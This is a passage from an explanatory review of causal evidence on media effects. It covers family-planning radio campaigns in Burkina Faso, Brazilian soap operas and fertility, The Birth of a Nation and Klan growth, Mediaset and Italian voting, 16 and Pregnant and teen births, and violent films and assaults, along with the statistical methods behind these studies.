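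To get a precise answer from so few stations, the researchers paired stations with similar rates of contraceptive use before assigning them, and chose women so that the groups had similar education, radio access and distance from a clinic. Within the same trial, they ran a second experiment that offered solar radios to randomly chosen women in households without a radio. This compared neighbours with each other, so it did not depend on the small number of stations.

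In campaign areas, women assigned a radio were 5.3 percentage points more likely to use modern contraception than women who were not. In the other areas, where stations kept their usual programmes, a radio reduced use by 4.6 points. The researchers found no increase in false beliefs about contraception that could explain this fall. They suspect that phone-in shows made women more aware that most people around them disapproved of contraception or did not use it. The fall was particularly large among women who already wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using contraception, while the number of children they wanted stayed the same.

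Earlier work on Brazilian soap operas had suggested almost the reverse, that new media lead women to have fewer children. Glennerster and colleagues think pressure to conform could explain both results, since the typical viewer of national television has a smaller family than the typical listener to village radio. If so, broadcasters can unintentionally reinforce a norm just by giving its supporters airtime.

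The campaign itself worked mainly by correcting factual mistakes. In campaign areas, 17% of women thought that contraception causes sterility, compared with 26% elsewhere. The campaign did not change how many children women wanted or their views on gender. Its effect was largest among women who had used contraception before, many of them inconsistently, and smaller among those who wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using any. It had no effect on women with no unmet need for contraception.

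Women with no radio used contraception at the same rate in campaign and comparison areas. This suggests that the campaign had little effect on people who did not listen to it, even in small villages where listeners could easily have told others about it. The effect of a controversial film that dominates the national news might spread further.

Clinic records support the survey, although less precisely. Clinics in campaign areas distributed about 11% more injectable contraceptives and 21% more packets of pills, though the increase in pills could be due to chance. In campaign areas, 15.9% of women had given birth in the past year, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. That difference was not quite significant at the 5% level, and the researchers had not registered births as an outcome in advance.

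### Cost per outcome

Because this trial measured how many more women used contraception, the researchers could estimate what each additional user cost. They made the same calculation for a nationwide version of the campaign, which began in 2019:

| | Pilot | Nationwide campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Women of childbearing age reached | 625,000 | 3.8 million |
| Additional contraceptive users | 32,000 | About 200,000 |
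| Cost per additional user per year | $39 | $7 |
| Cost per birth averted | $770 | $139 |

These figures imply a total cost of roughly $1.2 million a year for the pilot and $1.4 million for the national campaign. The main financial advantage of broadcasting is that reaching six times as many women cost only slightly more. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that adding family planning to other health services costs $30 to $60 per user, so the pilot was ordinary value for money and the national campaign looks excellent.

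But the trial did not measure the national campaign's effect. The table assumes that the campaign worked equally well everywhere, including in towns and in villages with different access to clinics and television. If it worked only in areas like those surveyed, the cost per user rises to $23, which would still be good value, and the cost per birth averted rises to $447. One of the three authors works for DMI, which ran the campaign, though she did not handle or analyse the data.

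A funder would find it much harder to estimate the cost per life saved by the child-survival campaign. The campaign could have been very good value at the optimistic end of the confidence interval, but at a risk ratio of 1.00 it saved nobody and the cost per life saved is infinite. Researchers can use clinic visits to model the number of lives saved, but this assumes that the extra visits brought seriously ill children to clinics able to treat them.

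### Reviews and publication bias

Reviews of many studies are not necessarily a safer guide than a few trials. Sarrassat and colleagues summarise four reviews published between 2001 and 2008, which concluded that well-made media campaigns can have small to moderate effects on health knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. Most of the evidence came from studies without random assignment, and the few randomised studies often found no effect.

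A 2014 review by Danielle Naugle and Robert Hornik covered media campaigns on child survival in poorer countries. Of 32 evaluations with moderate or stronger designs, 26 reported some positive effect on behaviour. But most of the programmes also used community events or personal contact with families, so the broadcasts' own contribution is unknown. A count of positive studies is also little help in estimating the average effect. Because the review covered advertising and news as well as drama, it is even weaker evidence about the effects of drama alone.

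Naugle and Hornik acknowledged that successful campaigns were probably more likely to be published. This publication bias can greatly inflate the average effect. Suppose many teams test dramas that raise support for some behaviour by 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. If journals publish only significant positive results, readers will see about a sixth of the trials, and the average published effect will be 5 points. A meta-analysis of the published trials would make this inflated estimate look more precise.

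Apart from publication bias, randomised studies may look less successful because, as Hornik has suggested, many of them exposed people to too little of the campaign to have an effect. DMI came to the same view from experience, so its campaigns ran many spots a day. But the child-survival trial shows that heavy exposure does not guarantee a measurable benefit. In that trial, 82% of mothers in the campaign areas recognised the spots.

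As with the *Just Mercy* experiment, the researchers registered their plans for both Burkina Faso trials. They published the disappointing result on child deaths alongside the more encouraging clinic figures, so readers can judge the campaign by the outcome it was meant to change. The two trials are probably more useful to a funder than an average of dozens of selected successes.

### Why laws may be different

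A woman in Burkina Faso who stops believing that an implant will make her sterile can go to a clinic and get one. The researchers chose villages within 5 kilometres of a health centre, and very few clinics had run out of contraceptives. A Ugandan woman who reports a beating may need action only from the village chairperson. But someone who wants a new national law can do very little alone. Even if a drama persuades her, she must make the law a priority, and so must many others, before legislators have much reason to respond.

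Laws also have organised opponents. All the community stations in Burkina Faso agreed to air the family planning campaign, and the government supported its aim. Some callers to phone-in shows were hostile, but no rival organisation broadcast ten spots a day against contraception. A film that threatens an industry is likely to provoke lobbying, as *The Day After Tomorrow* did, and a village trial doesn't measure how much of a drama's effect would remain after that.

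The clearest successes also involved beliefs that better information could correct, or actions that people already had some reason to take. Many legislative disputes are instead about which risks to accept and who should pay. The Ugandan dramas did not change views on whether violence could be justified, and the family planning campaign did not change how many children women wanted. A drama might therefore help a law more by persuading its supporters to act than by converting its opponents.

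The trials give some reason to expect a wider political effect. Rwandan listeners became more willing to challenge a proposal to hand property to the authorities, and Ugandan women became more willing to approach local leaders. If a drama shows people that others share their concern, they may also become more willing to write to a legislator or join a campaign. But the trials measured these changes in small communities, where people know each other and can quickly see whether others support them.

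Even a very large trial of this kind would miss much of a drama's effect on national policy. If *New Dawn* had persuaded Rwanda's government to change a law, the change would have applied in all 12 communities, including those that heard the health drama, so comparing them would have shown no difference.

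## Natural experiments from where films and channels arrived

Commercial broadcasters and film distributors have often reached some towns years before others, because transmitters take time to build or because a film had to travel from one theatre to the next. Researchers don't get to choose which towns come first, but they can compare places that already had the channel or film with places that didn't yet have it. Such a natural experiment can cover a whole country for decades, which would be hard to do in a village trial. Its weakness is that somebody chose the order of arrival, often for reasons that could also affect the outcome.

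### Comparing many places over many years

The usual method, two-way fixed effects, extends difference-in-differences to any number of places and years:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ + δXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome in area i in year t, such as the average number of children per woman. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the area has the channel that year and 0 if it does not, so β is the estimated effect of the channel. The other terms remove rival explanations:

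- αᵢ is a constant for each area. It removes differences that stay the same over the years, such as a remote location or a strong religious tradition.
- γₜ is a constant for each year. It removes changes that affect all areas equally, such as a recession or a national fall in the birth rate.
- Xᵢₜ stands for measured traits that change at different speeds in different areas, such as wealth, and δ for their effects.

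The error term, εᵢₜ, contains everything else that affects the outcome. The estimate is reliable only if nothing in the error term is related to when the channel arrived. This condition is a version of the parallel trends assumption.

γₜ also removes any part of the release effect that reaches every area equally, such as a new national law.

Staggered arrival causes another problem when the channel's effect grows or shrinks over time. Here is an invented example with two towns, where nothing except the channel affects support for some policy:

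| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (channel arrives in year 2) | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| Town B (channel arrives in year 3) | 50% | 50% | 52% |

The channel makes support 2 points higher in its first year, and 6 points higher in its second, than it would otherwise have been. The regression estimates an effect of zero because it averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, support rises by 2 points in town A and does not change in town B, which gives an effect of +2. Between years 2 and 3, town B gets the channel and support there rises by 2 points. The regression now uses town A as the comparison, where support rises by 4 points because the effect is still growing, so it gives an effect of 2 − 4 = −2. If support in town A had reached 60% in year 3, the overall estimate would have been −2, as if the channel had reduced support.

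Around 2020, econometricians developed methods that address this problem by comparing places that have just received the channel only with places that don't have it yet or never get it. These methods estimate a separate effect for each group of places and each year since arrival, then average the results. In the example, they would correctly estimate an effect of 2 points in the first year, but they could not estimate the effect in the second year, because by then every town has the channel. They also don't help if parallel trends fails.

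### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from about 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy to limit births and for a time banned advertising for contraceptives. Over the same period, much of the country began watching the evening soap operas, or novelas, on the Rede Globo network. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) tested whether the novelas contributed to the fall.

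In a 2008 version of the study, La Ferrara and colleagues examined 115 novelas and found that 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. The families were small partly because a typical plot followed four or five of them, and large ones would have made the cast unmanageable. The novelas did not discuss family planning directly, but some of the writers opposed the military government and used their plots to promote ideas such as women's independence.

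Globo's signal reached only 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments often awarded broadcasting licences to political allies, so the timing is less likely to have followed local birth rates. But Globo also reached the more developed areas first, where families were already smaller. When the comparison adjusted only for the year, women in areas with Globo had 0.3 fewer children on average. Adding a constant for each area reduced the difference to about 0.03, so lasting differences between areas explain about nine tenths of the original gap.

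An effect of 0.03 children is small compared with an average of 2.67, but that average covers women of all ages from 15 to 49 and changes slowly. The researchers also estimated Globo's effect on the chance that a woman gave birth in a given year. *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2015) reports that Globo reduced this chance by 0.5 percentage points, or about 5%, roughly the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. Globo's expansion accounted for about 7% of the fall in that chance between 1980 and 1991, so even if the estimate is right, most of the fall had other causes.

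The effect was larger among poorer and less educated women, who had fewer other sources of information about how people lived elsewhere. The effect on women under 25 was not significant, but women aged 25 to 44 had fewer births, which suggests that the novelas led women to stop having children sooner, not to start later. This matches the wider pattern in Brazil, where the age at which women had their first child stayed about the same.

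The main worry is that birth rates were already falling faster in the areas that Globo was about to reach. La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign of this in the ten years before the signal arrived. The extra decline began afterwards and then stayed about the same size. Globo's later arrival in an area did not predict that area's earlier birth rate, and its presence in neighbouring areas did not predict local births. Something else could have caused the decline, but its timing would have had to match the transmitters' closely across thousands of areas.

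The study came out before the newer methods for handling staggered arrival. This matters most for the estimate of 0.03, which uses the number of children women have had so far. If Globo prevented a few births every year, its effect on that total would keep growing, and the areas it reached early would make poor comparisons for the areas it reached later. This would probably make the estimate too small. The yearly estimates should be less biased, since the effect on births each year seems to have stayed fairly constant, though the evidence for that comes from a similar regression.

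### Whether the content of the novelas mattered

Television could also reduce births by keeping people busy in the evening. To see whether parents were copying the novelas, La Ferrara and colleagues looked at the names of children born in 1994 in 366 areas. In 33% of the areas with Globo's signal, the 20 most popular names included the name of a leading character in one of that year's novelas. In areas without the signal, the figure was 8.5%. Adjusting for wealth, education and other traits hardly changed the gap.

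Only 47 of the 366 areas had no signal, so the 8.5% represents four areas. Writers may also have picked names that were already fashionable in the places Globo reached, but the researchers note that names in novelas tend to be unusual. The names are good evidence that people watched and imitated the novelas, but weaker evidence of an effect on family size, since naming a baby after a character is much easier than deciding not to have another child.

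The fall in births was larger in the year after a novela whose heroine rose in society, and among women within four years of a leading character's age. Plots and characters' ages varied from year to year, so a steady trend towards smaller families would not easily produce this pattern.

The researchers also studied SBT, Brazil's second-largest network, which started in 1980 and relied on imported programmes, including Mexican soap operas. Its arrival had no significant effect on births, even in areas without Globo. This suggests that having another channel was not enough to affect births. But SBT had a much smaller audience, so a similar effect on each viewer would have been harder to detect.

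DellaVigna and La Ferrara point out that the effect of a programme always depends on what people would otherwise have been doing. If novelas replaced evenings with friends who had large families, some of the fall in births could come from seeing less of those friends. An estimate of the effect of a channel's arrival combines the effect of what viewers watched with the effect of what they gave up, and researchers rarely know what they gave up.

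The census did not record what women thought, but a smaller study in India did. According to DellaVigna and La Ferrara, Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of them got cable television during that time. In those 21 villages, people came to accept wife-beating in fewer situations and had a weaker preference for sons, and women were less likely to be pregnant. Because cable brings many programmes at once, it is harder to tell from this study than from the Brazilian one which programmes mattered.

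### Lynchings and riots after *The Birth of a Nation*

D.W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) depicts the founding of the Ku Klux Klan, portraying the Klansmen as heroes and Black men as predators. The film was three hours long and needed special equipment and an orchestra, so companies of 50 to 100 people took it from town to town for nearly five years. By the end of 1919 it had played in 621 of about 3,100 American counties. The original Klan had died out in the 1870s, but a new one started in Georgia six months after the film's premiere and had over four million members by 1924.

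Historians had long suspected a connection between the film *The Birth of a Nation* and racial violence. Ang's study of the same name tested this using dates and places from more than 6,000 newspaper advertisements. It compared the change in a county's weekly chance of a lynching or race riot after the film first arrived with the change in other counties in the same state. Most counties never received the film during the roadshow, so its staggered arrival was less of a problem than in Brazil.

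Ang found that lynchings and riots both rose about fourfold when the film arrived, but these increases amount to very few events. Across 621 counties over five weeks, his estimates imply one additional riot and three or four additional lynchings, when the average rate would have produced about one lynching. Neither increase was significant at the 5% level by the usual test (p = 0.06 for lynchings and p = 0.30 for riots).

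The usual test can be unreliable with so few events, so Ang also randomly reshuffled the arrival dates among the counties in each state 500 times. The rise in lynchings was as large as the real one in 0.4% of the reshuffles, and the rise in riots was as large in 7.4%. The evidence for an effect on riots is therefore weaker than the evidence for an effect on lynchings. The rise in lynchings is unlikely to be a coincidence, provided that the order in which the film reached counties within a state was unrelated to racial tension.

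Ang also found no similar rise in violence after the arrival of *Mickey*, a hugely popular comedy from 1918. In states where more people lived near a showing of *The Birth of a Nation*, killings of minorities, but not of white people, increased over the following decade. The counties where violence followed the film already had a history of more racial violence, so the film may have done more to bring together people who were already racist than to make others racist.

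### Theatres as an instrument for Klan support

Difference-in-differences could not show whether the film helped the new Klan grow, because the Klan did not exist before the film and so had no earlier trend. Ang therefore used an instrument, as researchers do with random invitations to a screening. Suppose the share of people who have seen a film is 20 percentage points higher in a town with a cinema than in a town without one, and support for some policy is 1 point higher. If the cinema affects support only through the film, the implied effect per added viewer is 1 divided by 0.20, or 5 points.

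The exclusion restriction is the condition that the cinema affects support only through the film. Even a small breach can cause a large error, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies any other effect of the cinema by five. If newsreels at the same cinema produced 0.6 of that 1 point, the film would account for only 0.4, and its effect per added viewer would be 2 points instead of 5. The instrument also has to be unrelated to other causes of support, such as the size or wealth of the town.

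Ang's instrument was whether a county had a theatre in 1914, the year before the film came out. After adjustment for population, religion, newspapers and many other traits, counties with a theatre were 21.9 percentage points more likely to show the film and 14.5 points more likely to have had a Klan chapter by 1930. Dividing 14.5 by 0.219 gives an effect of 66 points for counties that showed the film only because they had a theatre.

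The 66-point estimate is very large, given that only 31% of all counties had a chapter. An ordinary comparison with the same adjustments found that counties that showed the film were 11 points more likely to have one. Ang gives two reasons why 11 points may be too low. Some showings left no surviving advertisement, so some counties in the comparison group had probably shown the film. Distributors also favoured wealthy towns, whereas the Klan recruited mainly from the lower middle class. But if theatres affected the Klan in ways other than by showing the film, 66 points is too high. In counties with a digitised newspaper from 1915, where fewer showings should be missing, the estimates were still far apart, at 12 and 53 points.

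### Whether places with theatres differed anyway

Counties with theatres tended to have more people and larger towns, which could have made it easier to start a Klan chapter with or without the film. If these differences still made a chapter 5 percentage points more likely after Ang's adjustments, the estimated effect of the film would fall from 66 to 43 points. If they made a chapter 14.5 points more likely, the estimated effect would fall to zero.

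After Ang's adjustments, having a theatre in 1914 was almost unrelated to earlier race riots, the share of Black people who were enslaved in 1860, or votes for the Democrats, then the more racist party. This makes it less likely that theatres were simply more common in racist places, but places with and without theatres may still have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how readily people joined clubs.

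Kansas provides a better test, because its governor banned the film until the mid-1920s. If counties with theatres attracted the Klan for some other reason, they should have done so in Kansas too. Instead, Kansas counties with a theatre were 14 percentage points less likely to have a chapter. With only 105 counties, the margin of error is wide, from roughly −36 to +8 points, but it excludes the 14.6-point increase Ang found in the other states. The main limitation is that Kansas is only one state, and the relationship between theatres and the Klan may have been different there for local reasons.

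Kansas also makes it harder to credit the film with the Klan's national growth. The state had 50% to 100% more Klan members, relative to its population, than neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri, and about 35% of its counties had a chapter, a slightly higher share than elsewhere. So the Klan could flourish without local showings. The film could still have helped it in Kansas indirectly, because the new Klan everywhere used burning crosses, which it took from the film, and wore white robes as its uniform.

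Ang also looked at when each county's first theatre opened. Counties whose first theatre opened before 1918 were more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930 than counties with no theatre, while those whose first theatre opened later were not. This fits the dates of the film's tour. But counties that got a theatre early were probably more prosperous and better connected than those that got one later, so this comparison is a weaker test than the ban.

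*Mickey* also helps to check whether theatres mattered because of the other films they showed. Counties that showed it were more likely to have a Klan chapter only because many of them had also shown *The Birth of a Nation*. These checks make it fairly likely that *The Birth of a Nation* helped the Klan to spread, but they are much weaker evidence for the size of the effect. Among counties with low church membership, the estimated effect was 101 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability.

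Ang calculates that the roadshow brought more than a million men into the Klan. He gets this figure by scaling up differences between places to the whole country. The figure is too low if men in counties without the film joined partly because of the national organisation it inspired, and too high if some men who joined in counties with the film would otherwise have joined through a nearby chapter.

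### A century later

Ang applied the same method to recent data. He estimates that counties that showed the film were 37 percentage points more likely to have a hate group between 2000 and the late 2010s, and had about 1.2 more hate crimes a year per 100,000 people, an increase of 85% over the average. He found no clear effect on hate crimes against white people, or on hate groups that were not white supremacist.

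For these estimates to be right, having a theatre in 1914 must not have affected hate groups or hate crimes in any other way for a hundred years. Theatre towns may have developed differently, or their police may now be more willing to record an attack as a hate crime. Better recording should also have raised the figures for anti-white crimes. Ang finds no effect on those, which makes the second explanation less likely, though his estimate is imprecise. He suggests that the effect lasted because Klan chapters survived, splintered and helped other groups to recruit. His analysis attributes almost all of the long-run effect to the early chapters, but it relies on even stronger assumptions than the original estimate.

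The evidence about policy is thinner. Ang found no effect on the Democratic share of the vote or on how conservative members of Congress were. These are crude measures, and the Klan had supporters in both parties. A 1946 Gallup survey comes closer to measuring policy views. In states where a larger share of American-born white men lived in counties that had shown the film, people were less likely to favor banning the Klan. But the survey took place more than 25 years after the roadshow and recorded people's states but not their counties.

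### The same film and national reconciliation

*The Birth of a Nation* also promotes the idea that white Northerners and Southerners should forget the Civil War and unite. In *Reconciliation Narratives*, Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) studied whether the film had that effect. They reconstructed its spread month by month from archives, as an earlier version of the paper describes, and found that the film made public discourse more patriotic and less divisive, increased military enlistment, and brought the cultures of the North and South closer together.

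Esposito and colleagues argue that the film achieved this by giving white Americans a common enemy. The University of Oxford's *PPE Centenary Lecture*, which presented the research, said that a division between Black and white replaced the one between North and South. The reconciliation and the violence are therefore compatible. An evaluation would need to measure both patriotism and lynchings, because patriotism alone would make the film look like a success and lynchings alone would leave out much of its effect.

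The two studies support each other to some extent. Ang reports that the teams worked independently before sharing their data, and that their records of where the film played agree for 83% of counties. His results on the Klan also hold when he uses the other team's instrument, showings of the 1914 film *The Million Dollar Mystery*. But that instrument has much the same weakness as his own, because a place that showed a popular film in 1914 probably had a theatre and the kind of population that supported one. Both teams also relied on newspapers to find showings. This matters especially for changes in public discourse, because Esposito and colleagues measured those from newspaper text too, so gaps in the archives could affect both the record of showings and the measure of discourse.

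### Light entertainment and votes in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s, about a decade before he first ran for office in 1994. Some towns could watch it years before others. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with early access to Mediaset were more likely to vote for his party, and that the difference lasted for five elections. According to a 2015 version of the paper, the network showed only light entertainment before 1985.

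An earlier draft, *Voting Alone?* (2013), put the difference at 1 to 2 percentage points between towns that had Mediaset before 1985 and towns that got it later. It also used the landscape, because a hill between a town and a transmitter can block the signal. The location of hills has little to do with a network's business plans, which reduces the concern that Mediaset went first to places that already suited Berlusconi. But hills can also affect politics by making towns poorer or more isolated, so the best comparison is between towns on similar land that differ only in what stands between them and the transmitter.

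The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. Durante and colleagues found that people who had watched entertainment television as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and argue that this made them more vulnerable to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. The activities that television replaced, such as reading or playing in a team, may matter more here than anything on screen.

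This explanation cannot account for the elderly viewers, who were adults long before Mediaset existed. They may have grown attached to the network and kept watching when Berlusconi was a candidate, in which case later programmes could have persuaded them. Early viewers may also have felt warmly towards Berlusconi for bringing them their favourite shows. Comparing early and late towns measures the combined effect of all of these.

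An effect of one or two percentage points can decide a close election, but the estimate compares towns that got Mediaset early with towns that got it later, not with a country that never had it. If a few years of viewing were enough to change someone's politics, the later towns would have changed too, and Mediaset's total effect would be larger than the estimate.

### Content, dose and persistence

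The three cases differ greatly in what people watched and how much of it:

| | Brazilian novelas | *The Birth of a Nation* | Mediaset in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Small families, but no direct message about family planning | Heroic Klansmen and racist stereotypes | Light entertainment |
| Dose | Evening episodes for years | One three-hour film | Regular viewing, with a head start for some towns |
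| Main estimate | About 5% fewer births a year | 66 points more likely to have a Klan chapter | 1 to 2 points more of the vote for Berlusconi's party |
| How long it lasted | At least ten years, while broadcasts continued | Up to a century | Five elections, or almost two decades |

The largest estimate comes from the smallest exposure, a single film. One reason may be that audiences had never seen anything like *The Birth of a Nation*, and so reacted more strongly than a modern audience would. Ang notes that most earlier films were short comedies. Recruiters also used the film. When it opened in Atlanta, the new Klan's founder placed newspaper advertisements for members beside the showtimes. But instrumental-variable estimates can be too large, so the method may explain part of the difference from the television estimates.

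Persistence means something different in each case. Brazilian viewers could watch a new novela every year, so the study cannot show how long the effect would have lasted if Globo had closed. In Italy, the difference remained after the later towns also had access, which is better evidence that early viewing had a lasting effect. *The Birth of a Nation* was shown only briefly in each town, though it sometimes returned, so any effect decades later must have survived through people and organisations.

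The evidence that content mattered is strongest for Brazil, where researchers could compare different plots, characters and networks. For *The Birth of a Nation*, the evidence is the contrast with *Mickey* and the rituals that the Klan copied from the screen. Mediaset's programmes in Italy had no political message, yet they seem to have changed votes. A search for films with an explicit message would have missed both the novelas and Mediaset.

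None of these studies shows a law changing, and their method is becoming harder to use. As Ang points out, cinemas and streaming services now release most films across the country at the same time, so researchers can't compare towns that have a film with towns still waiting for it. *An Inconvenient Truth* was an exception, because some Americans lived much closer than others to a cinema that showed it.

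## Designs based on ratings and release dates

Even when a film opens everywhere on the same day, its audience is larger in some places than in others, so researchers can test whether opinion or behaviour changed more where more people watched. Audiences also vary from day to day, so researchers can test whether an outcome changes when millions of people are watching.

Comparing places by audience size is a form of difference-in-differences in which every place gets the film, but the share of people who watch it varies. Suppose 10% of people in one city and 4% in another see a film about nuclear weapons. Support for arms control talks then rises by 3 points in the first city and 1.8 points in the second. The first city's audience share is 6 points higher and its rise in support is 1.2 points larger, which implies that the film raised support among viewers by 20 points on average (1.2 / 0.06).

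However, audience size reflects local taste. People in the first city may have bought more tickets because a peace movement was growing there, and that movement could have produced the extra 1.2 points without the film. In that case, the two cities were not on parallel trends, and the estimate is too high.

### *16 and Pregnant* and teenage births

The best-known study of this type is about MTV's reality series *16 and Pregnant*, which began in June 2009 and followed teenagers through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. Conversable Economist's *How MTV's 16 and Pregnant Reduced Teen Pregnancy* (2015) quotes a count of 47 pregnancies on the show. In 36 of them, the girl had used no contraception, and just over half of the couples had split up or were under great strain by the end of the episode. Some critics feared that the show made teenage pregnancy look glamorous.

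Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that *16 and Pregnant* reduced teenage births by 4.3% in the 18 months after it first aired, which would be 24% of the total fall in that period. An early version of the study estimated a 5.7% reduction. WBUR's *How '16 and Pregnant' contributed to dropping teenage birth rates* (2025) still gave the earlier figure.

Kearney and Levine studied the effect of MTV's *16 and Pregnant* on births across 205 local television markets from 2005 to 2010, counting births by quarter of conception. They measured viewing with Nielsen ratings for people aged 12 to 24, where one point means that 1% of that age group was watching. Teenagers in markets where worry about pregnancy was growing might have been more likely to watch the show, so Kearney and Levine used MTV's ratings from the year before it began as an instrument. A teenager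 who already watched MTV was more likely to come across the show, whatever she thought about pregnancy.

Where MTV's earlier ratings were one point higher, ratings for *16 and Pregnant* were about 1.5 points higher and births fell by an additional 3.6%. Dividing 3.6 by 1.5 gives 2.4% fewer births for each rating point of the show.

That estimate looks too large for a rating point, which is only 1% of young people, but each point probably represents many more who saw the show at some time. *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, 2016) explains that the ratings covered only the evening slot for new episodes, in a few months of the year, and that MTV repeated episodes throughout the week. The ratings are also averaged through 2012, although the show's audience almost tripled in its first year. A girl who conceived in August 2009 therefore counts as exposed to episodes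 that MTV had not yet shown.

Kearney and Levine also looked for signs that the show made people think about contraception. Google searches and tweets about the show jumped when a new episode came out. In some of their analyses, searches and tweets containing "birth control" or "abortion" jumped too. Tweets about birth control were 12% higher on the day of a new episode and 23% higher the day after than during the rest of the week.

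### Effects before the show existed

MTV's popularity also depends on local taste. The instrument works only if, without the show, births in markets that watched a lot of MTV would have changed at the same rate as births elsewhere. Jaeger and colleagues tested this with placebo dates. They pretended that the show had started in an earlier quarter, discarded the data from after its real start, and ran the same analysis. People can't respond to a show before it exists, so the analysis should usually find no effect.

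Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, highlight two placebo dates that are far enough apart for the 18 months after each not to overlap:

| Assumed start of the show | Estimated change in births per rating point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 (placebo) | −1.6% | −3.3% to 0.0% |
| January 2007 (placebo) | −2.2% | −4.2% to −0.2% |
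| July 2009 (real) | −2.4% | −4.2% to −0.5% |

With a placebo date in 2007, the estimated fall in births is almost as large as with the show's real date. The researchers tried 11 placebo dates in all. Every estimate was negative, and nine were significant at the 10% level, five of them at the 5% level. These tests share much of their data, so they are much weaker evidence than 11 independent tests would be. After strict corrections for multiple testing in the researchers' 2016 paper, none of the placebo results was significant, but neither was the result for the real show.

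Jaeger and colleagues think the recession explains the pattern. Births to teenagers began to fall rapidly after 2007, well before the show began. Between 2007 and 2010, unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 rose by 8.8 percentage points for white Americans, 10.5 for Black Americans and 15.8 for Hispanic Americans. Birth rates fell faster among Black and Hispanic teenagers than among white teenagers, and MTV's popularity varied with a market's racial makeup.

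Kearney and Levine adjusted for each market's unemployment rate and racial makeup, but they assumed a rise in unemployment had the same effect on births everywhere. When Jaeger and colleagues allowed birth trends to differ according to a market's racial makeup or unemployment rate in 2005, the estimated effect of the show disappeared.

The Twitter results also depended on how the data were analyzed. Two thirds of new episodes came out on a Tuesday, and people may tweet more on some days than others. When Jaeger and colleagues adjusted for the day of the week and the month, the link between new episodes and tweets about birth control disappeared. Kearney and Levine had given more weight to days with more tweets. One episode came out on the day Michael Jackson died, which could have given that day extra weight for reasons unrelated to the show. Without the weights, the result for birth control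 was no longer significant.

The original analysis also left out the days between seasons. With those days included, tweets about birth control and abortion were 10% to 13% less common while a season was on.

### What survives of the estimate

Kearney and Levine (2016) replied in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, which has the same main title as the critique. They pointed out that the critics had reproduced all of their results. They accepted that births had followed different trends in the mid-2000s, but argued that a gradual trend is different from a sudden drop. Compared with the year before the show, births were 1.9% lower per rating point in the nine months after it began and 1.5% lower in the next nine. In the earlier periods, going back to 2005, they were 0.1% to 1.6% higher, and none of those differences was significant.

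Their best argument is that a steady decline would have continued through 2010, whereas births in markets that watched a lot of MTV dropped once relative to births elsewhere and then stayed roughly level. When the critics gave each market its own curved trend, the estimate for the original period fell only from 2.4% to 1.6%. It remained statistically significant in that period and in two of the three longer periods they tried.

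Kearney and Levine's own placebo test is less convincing. They analyzed the data as if the show had started in January 2008 and found a statistically insignificant fall of 1.3% for each point of MTV's earlier ratings. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.6% to a rise of 2.0%, which includes the 3.6% fall they attribute to the real show. The test could therefore easily have missed a bias large enough to explain their whole result.

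In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) estimated a significant effect of the show on births to white teenagers, which seem to have followed parallel trends before it aired. Trends among Black and Hispanic teenagers could not easily explain that result. But the 2018 critique they were answering had already tested white teenagers separately. When it gave each market its own straight-line trend, the estimate changed from a 2.4% fall in births per rating point to a 1.0% rise.

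Kearney and Levine object that separate trends for 205 markets over six years leave too little variation to measure an effect. The new estimate is indeed imprecise, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.1% to a rise of 4.1%. It shows how much the original result depends on assuming that the markets were on parallel trends, but not that the programme had no effect on white teenagers.

They also defend the Twitter data, citing many tweets in which people said the show made them want to take birth control. Those people may well have meant it, but the tweets cannot show how many of them changed their behavior.

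The sudden drop in births in 2009 makes it plausible that the show prevented some births. But the show began when the recession was at its worst, and a sudden shock to young people's job prospects could also have caused the drop. The 4.3% estimate is therefore not a reliable benchmark for what television can achieve.

### Violent films and assaults

In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna compared days instead of places. They used violence ratings and daily ticket sales to estimate how many Americans saw violent films each day from 1995 to 2004. On some weekends 12 million people saw a strongly violent film, such as *Hannibal*, and on others almost nobody did. If such films lead people to commit violence soon afterwards, assaults should rise on the days with the largest audiences.

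Instead, assaults fell. The table shows the change in violent crime for each additional million viewers:

| Time of day | Strongly violent films | Mildly violent films |
|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. to midnight | −1.3% | −1.1% |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | −1.9% | −2.1% |

Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. Films without violence had no significant effect.

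Rain could produce a misleading result because it fills cinemas and may also keep people from fighting in the street. The researchers adjusted for the weather and also predicted each weekend's audience from the following weekend's. Ticket sales fall at a fairly predictable rate, so a film with a large audience on its second weekend probably had a large one on its first. Rain that affected only the first weekend would not change this prediction. With these adjustments, the link between violent films and lower crime became stronger.

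They attribute the fall in assaults during the evening to people being in a cinema when they might otherwise have committed an assault. Young men commit more violent crime than most people and are especially likely to choose violent films. This doesn't explain the fall after midnight, when the films were over. Cinemas did not serve alcohol, so people who had spent the evening in one had probably drunk less. Assaults involving alcohol or drugs fell more than other assaults, and assaults by people just over the legal drinking age fell more than assaults by people just under it.

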